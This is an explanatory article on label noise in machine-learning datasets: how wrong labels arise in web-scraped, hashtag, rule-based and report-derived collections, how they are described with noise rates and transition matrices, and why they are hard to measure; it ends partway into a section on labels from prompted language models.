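# Label noise in web-scraped and machine-labelled datasets: how it degrades deep classifiers and why it is hard to detect

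## What a wrong label is and how label noise is described

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in a dataset, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". It is a problem for supervised classification, in which a program learns to sort inputs into categories from labelled examples. Careful labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so large collections often take their labels from cheaper but error-prone sources, such as search queries, hashtags, nearby text, hand-written rules or the output of another model. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the reported share of wrong labels in real datasets at 8% to 38.5%.

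An example has a true class and an observed label, and the two may differ. In *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, Frénay and Verleysen (2014) treat label noise as a process that affects only the label. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog, whatever its file name.

### How labels steer training

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as predicted probabilities. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the scores for one picture are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which softmax converts to 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

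Training also needs a number for how bad a prediction is. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the class on the label:

loss = −log p(given label)

If the label is "chicken", the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label is "dog", it is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the label's probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident prediction that conflicts with the label produces a large loss. The training program averages the loss over a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move each of the network's parameters to lower that average, moves them all slightly, and repeats this with the next batch.

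This procedure does not use the true class. Suppose the picture shows a chicken, but somebody labelled it "dog". The slope of the loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the one on the label. With the correct label, the chicken score would get an upward push of 0.31. With the wrong label, the dog score gets an upward push of 0.90 and the chicken score a downward push of 0.69. The wrong label pushes the scores harder than the correct one would because the network already gave "chicken" most of the probability. After enough passes over the data, a deep network can learn to predict "dog" for this picture.

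Practitioners divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set for the procedure above and the validation set to make decisions such as which learning rate to use, which network design to keep and when to stop. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished classifier will do on new inputs. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in its introductory machine-learning course, warns that validation and test sets "wear out", since every decision based on them fits the model a little more closely to their peculiarities. It also says that a good validation or test set should have enough examples for a statistically meaningful result, be representative of both the whole dataset and the data the model will receive in use, and contain no duplicates of training examples, but it does not list correct labels as a requirement.

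Randomly splitting a scraped collection puts the same kind of label errors into the training, validation and test sets. A validation set made up of held-out examples with unverified labels is called a noisy validation set. Because of these errors, *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) calls for a cleaned test set, with labels from a more trusted source or from human correction. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) go further in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, keeping both the validation and test sets free of noise in their experiments.

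### Clean labels, the noise rate and the transition matrix

A clean label is an example's true class or, since nobody can observe the true class directly, the best verified substitute for it. Verifying a label can take a lot of work. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a standard vision benchmark with 1,000 classes. The annotators judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, a species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

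Even labels made with this much care may need revision. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) went back to annotators with difficult images for which GPT-4o's answers differed from the new labels. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

Two quantities describe how the given labels relate to the clean ones. The noise rate, ε, is the share of examples whose given label is wrong. The transition matrix, T, breaks the errors down by class: its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Every image gets some label, so each row of T adds up to 1. The diagonal entries T_ii are the probabilities of a correct label. Weighting them by P(Y=i), the share of examples whose true class is i, gives the overall share of correct labels, and what remains is the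 noise rate:

ε = 1 − Σ_i P(Y=i)·T_ii

Notation varies between papers. Some write η, τ or δ for the noise rate. Chibane and colleagues put the true class in the columns of T rather than the rows, so readers may need to check which axis of a published matrix represents the true class.

A hypothetical dataset contains 5,000 photographs of cats, 3,000 of dogs and 2,000 of chickens. The labelling process often mixes up cats and dogs but rarely makes mistakes with chickens.

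| True class | P(label "cat") | P(label "dog") | P(label "chicken") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Chicken | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The noise rate is 1 − (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.92) = 1 − 0.788 = 0.212. Multiplying each row by the number of images in that class shows where the images can be expected to end up:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "chicken" | Total |
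|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4,000 | 900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Dog | 900 | 2,040 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Chicken | 100 | 60 | 1,840 | 2,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The off-diagonal cells add up to 2,120 wrong labels, or 21.2% of the collection. The rate varies by class, from 8% of the chickens to 32% of the dogs. Frénay and Verleysen point out that even when the overall rate is tolerable, the labels in some class, particularly a rare one, can have a very small chance of being correct. If chickens made up 1% of the photographs and every one of them had the wrong label, they would add only one percentage point to ε.

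In the bottom row, the label totals match the true class sizes exactly, although more than a fifth of the labels are wrong, because the errors in each direction cancel. The numbers here were chosen to produce that result, and real errors often do change the totals. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the small images of CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. The workers used the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. These totals look odd only to someone who knows that each class has 500 images.

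### Kinds of label noise

In symmetric noise, the simplest model, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Frénay and Verleysen describe it as tossing a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong and, if it is, rolling a fair die to choose the wrong label. A mislabelled cat photograph is as likely to be labelled "chicken" as "dog". With K classes, every diagonal entry of T is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). At the noise rate of the example above, the diagonal entries are 0.788 and the others are 0.106. Labels carry no information when all the rows of T are identical, which happens at 50% noise with two classes and at 90% with ten.

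In asymmetric noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. Mislabelled dogs, for example, are always labelled "cat". Song and colleagues call this pair noise and use "asymmetric" for any matrix in which some wrong labels are more likely than others. Researchers create both symmetric and asymmetric noise by taking a dataset with trusted labels and changing some of them according to a chosen matrix.

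Both are cases of class-conditional noise, in which the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. A single matrix T then describes the noise in the whole dataset. For example, annotators might label 30% of dogs as "cat", with the same error rate for dogs in full sun and dogs half hidden behind a sofa.

Label noise is instance-dependent when the chance of error depends on the particular image as well as its true class. A blurry X-ray, for example, is more prone to a wrong label than a clear one (*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026). In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), Islam, Kristiadi and Milani produced such errors on purpose by degrading images step by step and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. As the contrast of a dog photograph fell, the fur, snout and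 ears faded until mostly a silhouette remained, and "cat" became the plausible label. A bird under heavy pixel noise came to look like a frog in vegetation.

A single matrix gives only the average error rates for each class, which can hide large differences between images. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 dogs in the invented photographs are clear pictures with an error rate of 8%, and the other 1,000 are dark silhouettes with an error rate of 80%. That makes 160 plus 800 wrong labels, or 960, which is the 32% in the table, but that rate describes neither group. The overall rate also doesn't determine how much trouble the noise causes. Islam and colleagues found that Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two well-known methods for training on noisy labels, failed on noise from degraded images in ways they did not at comparable rates of noise from fallible labellers.

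Real human errors appear to be of this kind. Wei and colleagues also had three different workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Workers confused trucks with automobiles about 25–30% of the time, far more often than other pairs. The errors therefore depended strongly on the true class, but statistical tests showed that they also depended on the features of the images.

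Open-set noise covers examples whose true class is none of the dataset's classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, introduced the problem with a dataset of two classes, cat and jasmine, whose labelled pictures included a zoo map and a cartoon character. *Label Noise* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of the golfer Tiger Woods labelled "tiger" in a collection of animal images. T has no row for a golfer, and no class on the list would be a correct label. Such images still count towards the noise rate. If 500 photographs of furniture were added to the invented collection, none could be labelled correctly, and the noise rate would rise from 21.2% to about 25% (2,620 of 10,500). Most of the older correction methods assume that the true class is on the list, so Wang and colleagues regarded them as vulnerable to open-set noise. *Forget or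 Fine-tune?* (2026) counts open-set noise among the four common types, along with symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise.

Statisticians classify label noise by what it depends on, using terms that Frénay and Verleysen adapted from work on missing data. Noise *completely at random* depends on neither the true class nor the image, and symmetric noise is an example. Noise *at random* depends only on the true class, and noise *not at random* also depends on the image.

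### Neighbouring problems

Label noise is different from noise in the inputs. A blurred photograph of a dog labelled "dog" is a noisy input with a correct label, although blur can cause labelling mistakes.

Some examples have several valid labels. One ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone, so its label is correct but incomplete. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label for 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images, and no valid label for another 3.8%.

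The label errors discussed here are accidents of data collection. Label poisoning, by contrast, is deliberate, and an attacker can pick the labels that do the most damage. NIST, the US standards institute, defines one form, *label flipping*, as an attack by an adversary who can change only the training labels.

### When nobody holds verified labels

Filling in the two tables above required knowing what every photograph showed. The owner of a scraped collection has only the pictures and the bottom row of the second table: 5,000 "cat", 3,000 "dog", 2,000 "chicken". Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, knew of only a few real datasets in which anyone had identified the wrong labels. Seven years later, Wei and colleagues noted that most images in three large web collections still had no clean label to check against. Without clean labels, the owner does not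 know ε or T, and it is unclear whether they can be estimated from the data alone. The practical questions are how wrong labels affect a deep network trained on them, and whether anyone without verified labels could notice the damage or find the errors that caused it.

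## How wrong labels enter datasets collected from the web and social media

People can collect a million labelled photographs without paying for labels or looking at the pictures. They enter class names into an image search, save the results and use each search term as the label. Wrong labels enter at several points in this process, for different reasons.

### From a class name to a labelled image

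A collection usually begins with a list of class names. For WebVision, a dataset of 2.4 million web images, Li, Wang and colleagues (*WebVision Database*, 2017) used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. ImageNet defines each class by one or more synonyms, and they searched for each synonym separately, making 1,631 queries.

Ambiguous search terms cause the first errors. Two ImageNet classes share the name "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, so Li and colleagues changed the queries to "crane bird" and "crane truck, crane tower". A word can also be ambiguous when only one class uses it. The synonyms for the cigarette lighter class are "lighter, light, igniter, ignitor", and a search for "light" will probably return lamps and sunsets. When online workers later checked 200 images from this class, they confirmed the label for only 24, the fewest of all 1,000 classes, compared with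 a high of 199 for "tractor".

Image search results tend to become less accurate further down the list. Li and colleagues downloaded up to 2,000 images per query from Flickr, and as many as Google would return, usually 600 to 1,000. To limit these errors, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Webly Supervised Fine-Grained Recognition*, kept only the top 150 Bing results per class for three datasets: Web-aircraft (100 types of aircraft), Web-bird (200 species) and Web-car (196 models). For a larger dataset, WebiNat-5089, they took every image they could find of 5,089 species of plants and animals. They estimated that 65% to 73% of the labels in the three smaller datasets were correct, but only 36% in WebiNat-5089. Searching deeper probably explains only part of the gap, because many of the 5,089 species are obscure. For one insect, *Hordnia atropunctata*, the whole search left only four usable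 pictures.

Labelling an image with the search query that found it amounts to matching the class name against the text around the image, as Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. Mistakes in that text therefore become wrong labels. If a birdwatcher confuses two similar sparrows in a blog post, the photograph enters the dataset under the wrong species. The text can also be accurate but not describe the image, as when a restaurant review praises the lasagne beside a photograph of the terrace. Food-101N, which Lee, He and colleagues (2017) introduced in *CleanNet*, is open to this second kind of error because its 310,000 images of 101 dishes come from the review sites Yelp and TripAdvisor as well as from Google and Bing.

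Instead of relying on a search engine, some collectors use a program to extract labels from the text that accompanies each image. For the dataset now known as Clothing1M, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, gathered more than a million product photographs and their sellers' descriptions from online shops. They defined 14 classes of clothing and gave an image a label only if its description contained keywords for that class and no other. This rule excludes a listing that mentions both a hoodie and a jacket, but it doesn't catch a hoodie that the seller calls a jacket. Xiao and colleagues found that sellers have their own habits in naming similar clothes. They called the resulting errors "confusing" and distinguished them from "pure random" errors, in which the text belongs to a different picture or the program converts it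 into the wrong keyword.

Collectors then clean up the files. Li and colleagues dropped Flickr images whose shorter side was under 500 pixels and Google results with dead links. They compared the training images with the validation and test images and removed the 5,000 closest matches, so that a network could not score well by memorizing test images. Sun and colleagues deleted files that would not open and removed near-duplicates of test images in a similar way.

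None of these filters checks whether a label is correct. Removing duplicates may raise the noise rate a little, because an image almost identical to a verified photograph of a cardinal is probably labelled correctly. The effect could matter for Web-bird, where this step removed 10,710 of 29,098 images. The remaining images enter the training set under the class names that the search or the keywords gave them.

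### Estimating the noise rate

The published noise rates of these datasets come from samples that somebody checked afterwards.

| Dataset | Training images | Images checked | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | 1,000,000 | 72,409 | 38.5% |
| WebVision | 2,439,574 | 200,000 | 34% |
| Food-101N | about 310,000 | about 60,000 | about 20% |
| Web-aircraft | 13,503 | 5,000 across the three Web- sets | 27% |
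| Web-bird | 18,388 | (same sample) | 35% |
| Web-car | 21,448 | (same sample) | 33% |
| WebiNat-5089 | 1,184,520 | 10,000 | 64% |

The percentages measure somewhat different things. For Clothing1M, Xiao and colleagues assigned correct classes by hand to 72,409 images and compared them with the keyword labels, 61.54% of which were right. This comparison requires images with both kinds of label, and Lee and colleagues later found about 32,000 of these in the training and validation parts. Because the manual labels recorded the correct class and not just whether the keyword label was wrong, Xiao and colleagues could also publish a full table of confusions. About 62% of sweaters were labelled "knitwear", while 92% of shawls were labelled correctly.

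For WebVision, three workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether the label on each of 200,000 images was correct. At least two of the three agreed with the label for 66% of the images, and none did for about 20%. The remaining images, roughly 14%, had one vote in favour, so the noise rate of the sample could be from 20% to 34%, depending on whether those images are counted as mislabelled.

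The WebVision figure is also an average across classes, which may differ from the accuracy of the whole dataset. The sample contained 200 images from every class, but the classes range from 300 images to more than 10,000. Suppose one class has 10,000 images, 60% of them correctly labelled, and another has 300, with 90% correct. A sample of 200 from each would give an estimate of 75%, but the accuracy of the two classes together is 61%, because nearly all the images belong to the first.

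Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper check on WebVision. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and counted a label as correct if it was among the network's five most likely classes for the image. This check needs no workers and covers every image, but it can accept wrong labels when classes look alike, because the five most likely classes for a picture of one terrier breed are likely to include several other terriers.

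Food-101N has human checks for about 55,000 training images and 5,000 test images. Lee and colleagues estimated that 80% of the labels are correct, and in their test of error-finding methods, accepting every label as correct gave an average error of 19.66% per class. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained on 52,867 of the verified images and reported in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* that 18.4% of them, about 9,700, had wrong labels. The 19.66% figure is averaged over classes and the 18.4% figure over images, and they cover different parts of the data, so a gap of about one percentage point is unsurprising. The checkers recorded only whether a label was right, so if they rejected a photograph labelled "ramen", there is no record of what the dish was. Food-101N therefore has an estimate of the noise rate ε but no transition matrix T.

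The samples for the fine-grained datasets are much smaller. Sun and colleagues drew 100 of the 496 aircraft, bird and car classes and checked 50 images from each. If they chose classes in proportion to the number in each dataset, they checked about 1,000 images of aircraft, 2,000 of birds and 2,000 of cars. Independent random samples of that size would have a margin of error of two or three percentage points. The real margin must be wider, because the images came from only about a fifth of the classes, and error rates can vary widely between classes, as the lighters and tractors show. Sun and colleagues also note that only a few experts can label such classes correctly, and they call their own estimates rough. It seems safe to say that at least a quarter of the labels in each of the three datasets are wrong, but not that Web-bird is noisier than Web-car.

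### Hashtags

Social media can supply far more labelled images than a search engine. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs. They chose a list of hashtags and downloaded images that had at least one of them. They then merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They discarded every hashtag not on the list and used the rest as labels. Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, used the same approach for 3.6 billion images and about 27,000 merged hashtags.

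People who post photographs on social media often choose hashtags for reasons other than describing the picture. *Analyzing User Activities, Demographics, Social Network Structure and User-Generated Content on Instagram* (2014) found that the most common hashtags were "love", "follow" and "instagood", in that order. None of the top ten named an object or an animal, and users combined popular hashtags to gain followers. *HARRISON* (2016), a dataset for hashtag recommendation, includes #likeforlike, which advertises the post and is unrelated to the picture. Users also have an incentive to add extra hashtags, since tweets with hashtags get about twice as much interaction as tweets without them, according to research cited in *A Comprehensive Review on Hashtag Recommendation* (2025).

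Even a sincere hashtag can be a poor label, because people may use the same hashtag for different things. *Separating Self-Expression and Visual Content in Hashtag Supervision* (Veit, Nickel and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to hashtags being a form of self-expression, and so models the user as well as the image and the hashtag. Hashtags also vary in how much information they give about a picture. Mahajan and colleagues contrast #eiffeltower, which corresponds to a very specific scene, with #party, which could be almost anything. Across 5,730 hashtags, their network tended to predict those with more concrete meanings more accurately (a correlation of 0.43).

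Choosing the hashtags carefully removes some of the noise. Restricting the list to nouns from WordNet excludes #likeforlike but keeps #love, because "love" is a noun too. Choosing hashtags also can't prevent the wrong label that results when a dog owner adds #dog to a picture of a sunset.

Hashtags can also be missing. Someone who photographs a dog on a beach may write only #beach. Both groups trained their networks with the softmax and cross-entropy loss, dividing the target probability equally among an image's hashtags and giving every other hashtag a target of zero. If #beach is the only label, the target for "dog" is zero, so training lowers the dog score for a picture of a dog. Singh and colleagues expected many such omissions, since people rarely list everything in a photograph.

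They also repeated images with rare hashtags about 100 times to stop common hashtags from dominating the training. Any wrong label on one of those images is repeated too.

All this makes a noise rate difficult to define. The rate ε is defined for images with one label each, which is either right or wrong. In one of the Instagram datasets, an image has about two hashtags on average. One might be accurate and the other irrelevant, while a third that also applies is missing. Mahajan and colleagues considered the noise too difficult to describe exactly, so they measured the effect of adding more. They replaced randomly chosen hashtags with others, drawn according to how common each hashtag was, and trained networks on the altered data. They then trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels and tested the networks on ImageNet. Replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and replacing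 25% lowered it by around 2%.

The result is encouraging for using hashtags to pretrain a network that will later learn another task from better labels. It does not show how many hashtags were wrong to begin with. The added errors were also random, whereas people make errors that follow a pattern when they choose hashtags to gain followers or leave out obvious ones.

### Errors that depend on the picture

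Xiao and colleagues found that the hoodies in their collection that sellers had listed as jackets or windbreakers tended to resemble each other. Under class-conditional noise, every hoodie would instead have the same chance of being labelled "jacket". The researchers then trained a network to estimate how likely a picture's label was to be right from the picture alone. The estimates were 91% and 82% for two plain T-shirts, but 24% and 31% for two that could easily pass for chiffon tops.

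The distinction also had some practical value. Xiao and colleagues compared their method, which took the picture into account, with an older one that corrects for noise using one matrix for the whole dataset. Their method reached 78.2% accuracy on the clean test set, and the older one reached 76.2% using the matrix measured from the hand-checked labels. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the evidence from the hoodies.

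This kind of noise is to be expected from the way people write captions. People who name a garment or a bird are usually looking at it, or at a picture of it, and make more mistakes when it is hard to recognise. Wrong search results also tend to have something in common with the right ones. Jiang and colleagues collected wrongly labelled images from Google for a benchmark and noted that these looked more like true members of the class than the mislabelled images in symmetric noise do.

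Open-set noise, meaning images that belong to none of a dataset's classes, is common in web datasets because search engines search the whole web, not a collection limited to those classes. Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Unveiling Open-set Noise* with WebVision's class for the tench, a freshwater fish. They sorted example images from the class into correctly labelled images, closed-set noise (images that belong to another of WebVision's 1,000 classes) and open-set noise.

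It isn't always obvious whether an error is closed-set or open-set noise, because that depends on which classes the dataset has. Suppose a search for "tench" returns a goldfish and a carp. The goldfish is closed-set noise because ImageNet has a goldfish class, but the carp is open-set noise because ImageNet has no carp class. A photograph of the former US Navy submarine *Tench* would be closed-set noise, since ImageNet has a submarine class. A portrait of Watkin Tench, a British officer who wrote about the early colony in New South Wales, would be open-set noise. Someone correcting these labels could move the goldfish and the submarine to their proper classes, but would have to discard the carp and the portrait.

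To describe both kinds of error together, Feng and colleagues extend the transition matrix. If the dataset has A classes and the unwanted images come from B others, the matrix gets B extra rows, one for each outside class. It needs no columns for them, because every image in the collection carries one of the A names. (Feng and colleagues fill these columns with zeros to keep the matrix square.) They also let the matrix vary from image to image. For an image x, the expected shares of open-set and closed-set noise are

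O_x = Σ_{i=A+1}^{A+B} P(i | x)

C_x = Σ_{i=1}^{A} (1 − T_ii)·P(i | x)

Here P(i | x) is the probability that the image belongs to class i. The first sum contains no entries of T because any label is wrong for an image from outside the list. For example, a blurry picture of a fish might have a 50% chance of being a tench, a 20% chance of being a goldfish and a 30% chance of being a carp, which is not on the list. If a tench in a picture this blurry gets the right label 90% of the time and a goldfish 60%, then O_x is 0.30 and C_x is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the label has a 43% chance of being wrong. For a sharp photograph of a tench, the chance might be close to zero.

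Sun and colleagues classify the errors in their bird, car and aircraft datasets differently. Their "cross-domain" noise consists of images outside the subject, such as a picture in Web-bird with no bird in it, while "cross-category" noise covers birds labelled as the wrong species. A bird from a species that isn't among the dataset's 200 would count as cross-category, even though it is open-set noise. Counts of cross-domain images can therefore understate how much of the noise is open-set.

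### Why the exact rate stays unknown

Researchers who create artificial noise choose the noise rate, so they can train the same network at 10%, 20% and 40%. Images collected from the web already come with some wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues describe the noise level of such datasets as "fixed and unknown" because researchers cannot vary it for an experiment and most of the training labels have not been checked.

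Jiang and colleagues needed about 800,000 judgements to check 212,588 images for their benchmark. At the same number of judgements per image, checking WebVision's training set would take about nine million. In a comparison of noisy datasets, Wei and colleagues mark the noise rates for Clothing1M and Food-101N as estimates and give none for WebVision. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) still uses WebVision as its example of a dataset whose noise rate is hard to estimate accurately. This is a problem for training methods that discard a fixed share of suspicious examples, because their users have to decide how large that share should be.

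Outsiders cannot draw a sample from the Instagram datasets. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that other research groups could not find out exactly which images the study had used, or download them all. Singh and colleagues found that the images in their own collection changed over time, so the number of merged hashtags varied between 27,000 and 28,000 across experiments.

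## How wrong labels arise when software or a language model does the labelling

People write search queries and hashtags, even if they are not describing the picture. Many datasets now get their labels from a program instead. The program may apply rules that an expert wrote, extract labels from existing documents, or use a trained model's answers. In each case, it tends to repeat a mistake on every similar example.

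### Combining labelling functions

A labelling function is a rule that automatically assigns a label to an example or returns nothing. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented software that builds training sets from such rules. In its main example, the task is to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. One function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the names of the chemical and the disease. It returns True if the chemical comes first, False if the disease comes first, and nothing if the word is absent. This rule would wrongly return True for "We found no evidence that magnesium causes headaches."

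Other functions look up the chemical and the disease in a database and return True if the database lists the pair under "Causes" and False if it lists them under "Treats". Snorkel runs every function on every unlabelled example, estimates how accurate each function is, and uses these estimates to combine the functions' votes into one label per example. A network then trains on the combined labels.

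The software makes these estimates without any correct answers, using only how often the functions agree. A small case shows how this can work. Suppose three functions vote on every example in a two-class task. Their errors are independent, they are equally accurate on both classes, and each does better than guessing. Functions i and j, with accuracies a_i and a_j, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to

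2·P(i and j agree) − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

If functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a_1 − 1)² = 0.64, so function 1 is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for function 2 and 70% for function 3.

These accuracies then determine the label. Suppose function 1 returns True and the other two return False. If both classes are equally common, the relative weight of True is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and that of False is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The label is 49% True and 51% False, whereas a majority vote would give False. The network trains on the average of the two losses, weighted by these percentages, so such a doubtful label has little effect on it. On five real tasks, weighting the votes produced labels that were 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points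 more accurate than those from a majority vote.

The network can also recognise cases that the rules miss. None of the 33 labelling functions returned a label for the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration" in the medical collection, but a network trained on Snorkel's labels correctly identified the relation. Across Ratner and colleagues' test tasks, models trained on Snorkel's labels came within 3.6% on average of the performance achieved with large hand-labelled training sets.

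The accuracy estimates can be badly wrong when the errors are not independent. Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten labelling functions. Five always vote the same way and are right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A calculation that assumes independence gives an accuracy of 100% for the first five and 50% for the others, because perfect agreement counts as evidence of correctness under that assumption.

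Users of Snorkel often wrote labelling functions that depended on each other, for example by searching for similar phrases or drawing on overlapping databases. The software therefore detects pairs of functions with related votes and adjusts its estimates. This helps when some of the functions are independent. If all of them mislabel the same sentences, the votes don't distinguish those sentences from ones that all the functions label correctly.

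### Labels extracted from radiology reports

Hospitals keep a written report with each chest X-ray, so a program can label the images by searching the reports. The labels in ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, came from a program that matched keywords for 14 findings and tried to recognise sentences that rule a finding out. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used a more elaborate program to label 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital.

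Their program first searches the report's summary for phrases that radiologists had listed for each finding. It then applies rules that classify each mention as uncertain ("may represent mild edema") or negative ("no evidence of edema"), and counts any mention that matches no rule as positive. Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative.

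The order of the rules matters because "exclude pneumothorax" matches a rule for negatives, even in "cannot exclude pneumothorax", where the radiologist was unsure. Irvin and colleagues avoided this mistake by checking for "cannot exclude" first. Their program labels a mention positive if it matches no rule, so a negation that the rules miss becomes a positive label. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reprints a report from MIMIC-CXR, another large collection labelled with the CheXpert program. The report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but its label for pneumonia is positive. A likely reason is that the program connected "no" with "consolidation" but not with "pneumonia".

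To measure such errors, Irvin and colleagues had two radiologists label 1,000 reports by hand. They scored the program with F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it detects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Irvin and colleagues' program scored 0.969 for finding mentions, 0.952 for recognising negatives and 0.848 for recognising uncertainty, where 1 is a perfect score. The method behind ChestX-ray14 did worse on every finding they compared, and scored zero on negated mentions of an enlarged heart. But the test favoured their program, because all the reports came from Stanford, the same hospital whose reports they had used to develop its rules.

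These scores measure how well the labels match the reports, but a network trains on the images. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images from each class of ChestX-ray14 and judged whether the finding was visible. The check used two standards, a permissive one that accepted any plausible case and a stricter one closer to clinical practice. The table compares the results with the precision that the dataset's creators had measured against text reports from a different collection.

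| Label | Correct according to reports | Correct on the image, permissive | Correct on the image, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
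| Emphysema | not measured | 14% | 10% |

With only 50 images per class, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and other radiologists might have judged some images differently. The small gap for pneumonia could be due to chance, but the gap for enlarged hearts is too large for that. The check also covered only images that had the label, so it gives little evidence about findings that the program missed.

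Oakden-Rayner attributes much of the gap to the reports themselves. Radiologists write for doctors who already know the patient, and may leave out a known condition or write only "no change compared to previous". A program that extracts every word correctly would still mislabel such an image. *CheXpert* counts every X-ray as positive, uncertain or negative for each finding, which suggests that findings missing from the report were labelled negative, much as missing hashtags were in the Instagram datasets.

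Reports can also mention findings that another reader of the image would not see. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found 194 reports (20%) labelled abnormal where a review of the image showed no abnormality. One cause was borderline findings. For example, a radiologist writing a report may mention a slightly enlarged heart to be safe, while a radiologist labelling the image ignores it.

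Uncertain wording is also a problem, because most classifiers need a yes or a no. Reports often say "atelectasis versus consolidation" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid), and the CheXpert program marks both as uncertain. Radiologists who looked at the images often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. Converting every "uncertain" to "positive" would therefore tend to label atelectasis correctly and consolidation incorrectly.

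Despite these errors, a network can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Irvin and colleagues tested their best models on 500 X-ray studies, using the majority opinion of five radiologists as the correct answer. On four of five findings, the models did at least as well as the labels extracted from the reports, even when every uncertain label counted as correct. Errors that follow no visible pattern can partly cancel out over thousands of images.

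Emphysema is a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" means air trapped under the skin. The program that labelled ChestX-ray14 apparently did not distinguish the two, and 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin. The most consistent visual pattern for a network to learn from that label is therefore air under the skin rather than lung disease.

### Labels from a prompted language model

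A large language model can label text without rules or training examples for the task. The user writes a prompt with instructions, a list of classes and the text. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the words it produces become the label. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) give the example of sorting students' study goals into "specific" and "vague". They warn that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label, and that small changes to the prompt can change the labels.

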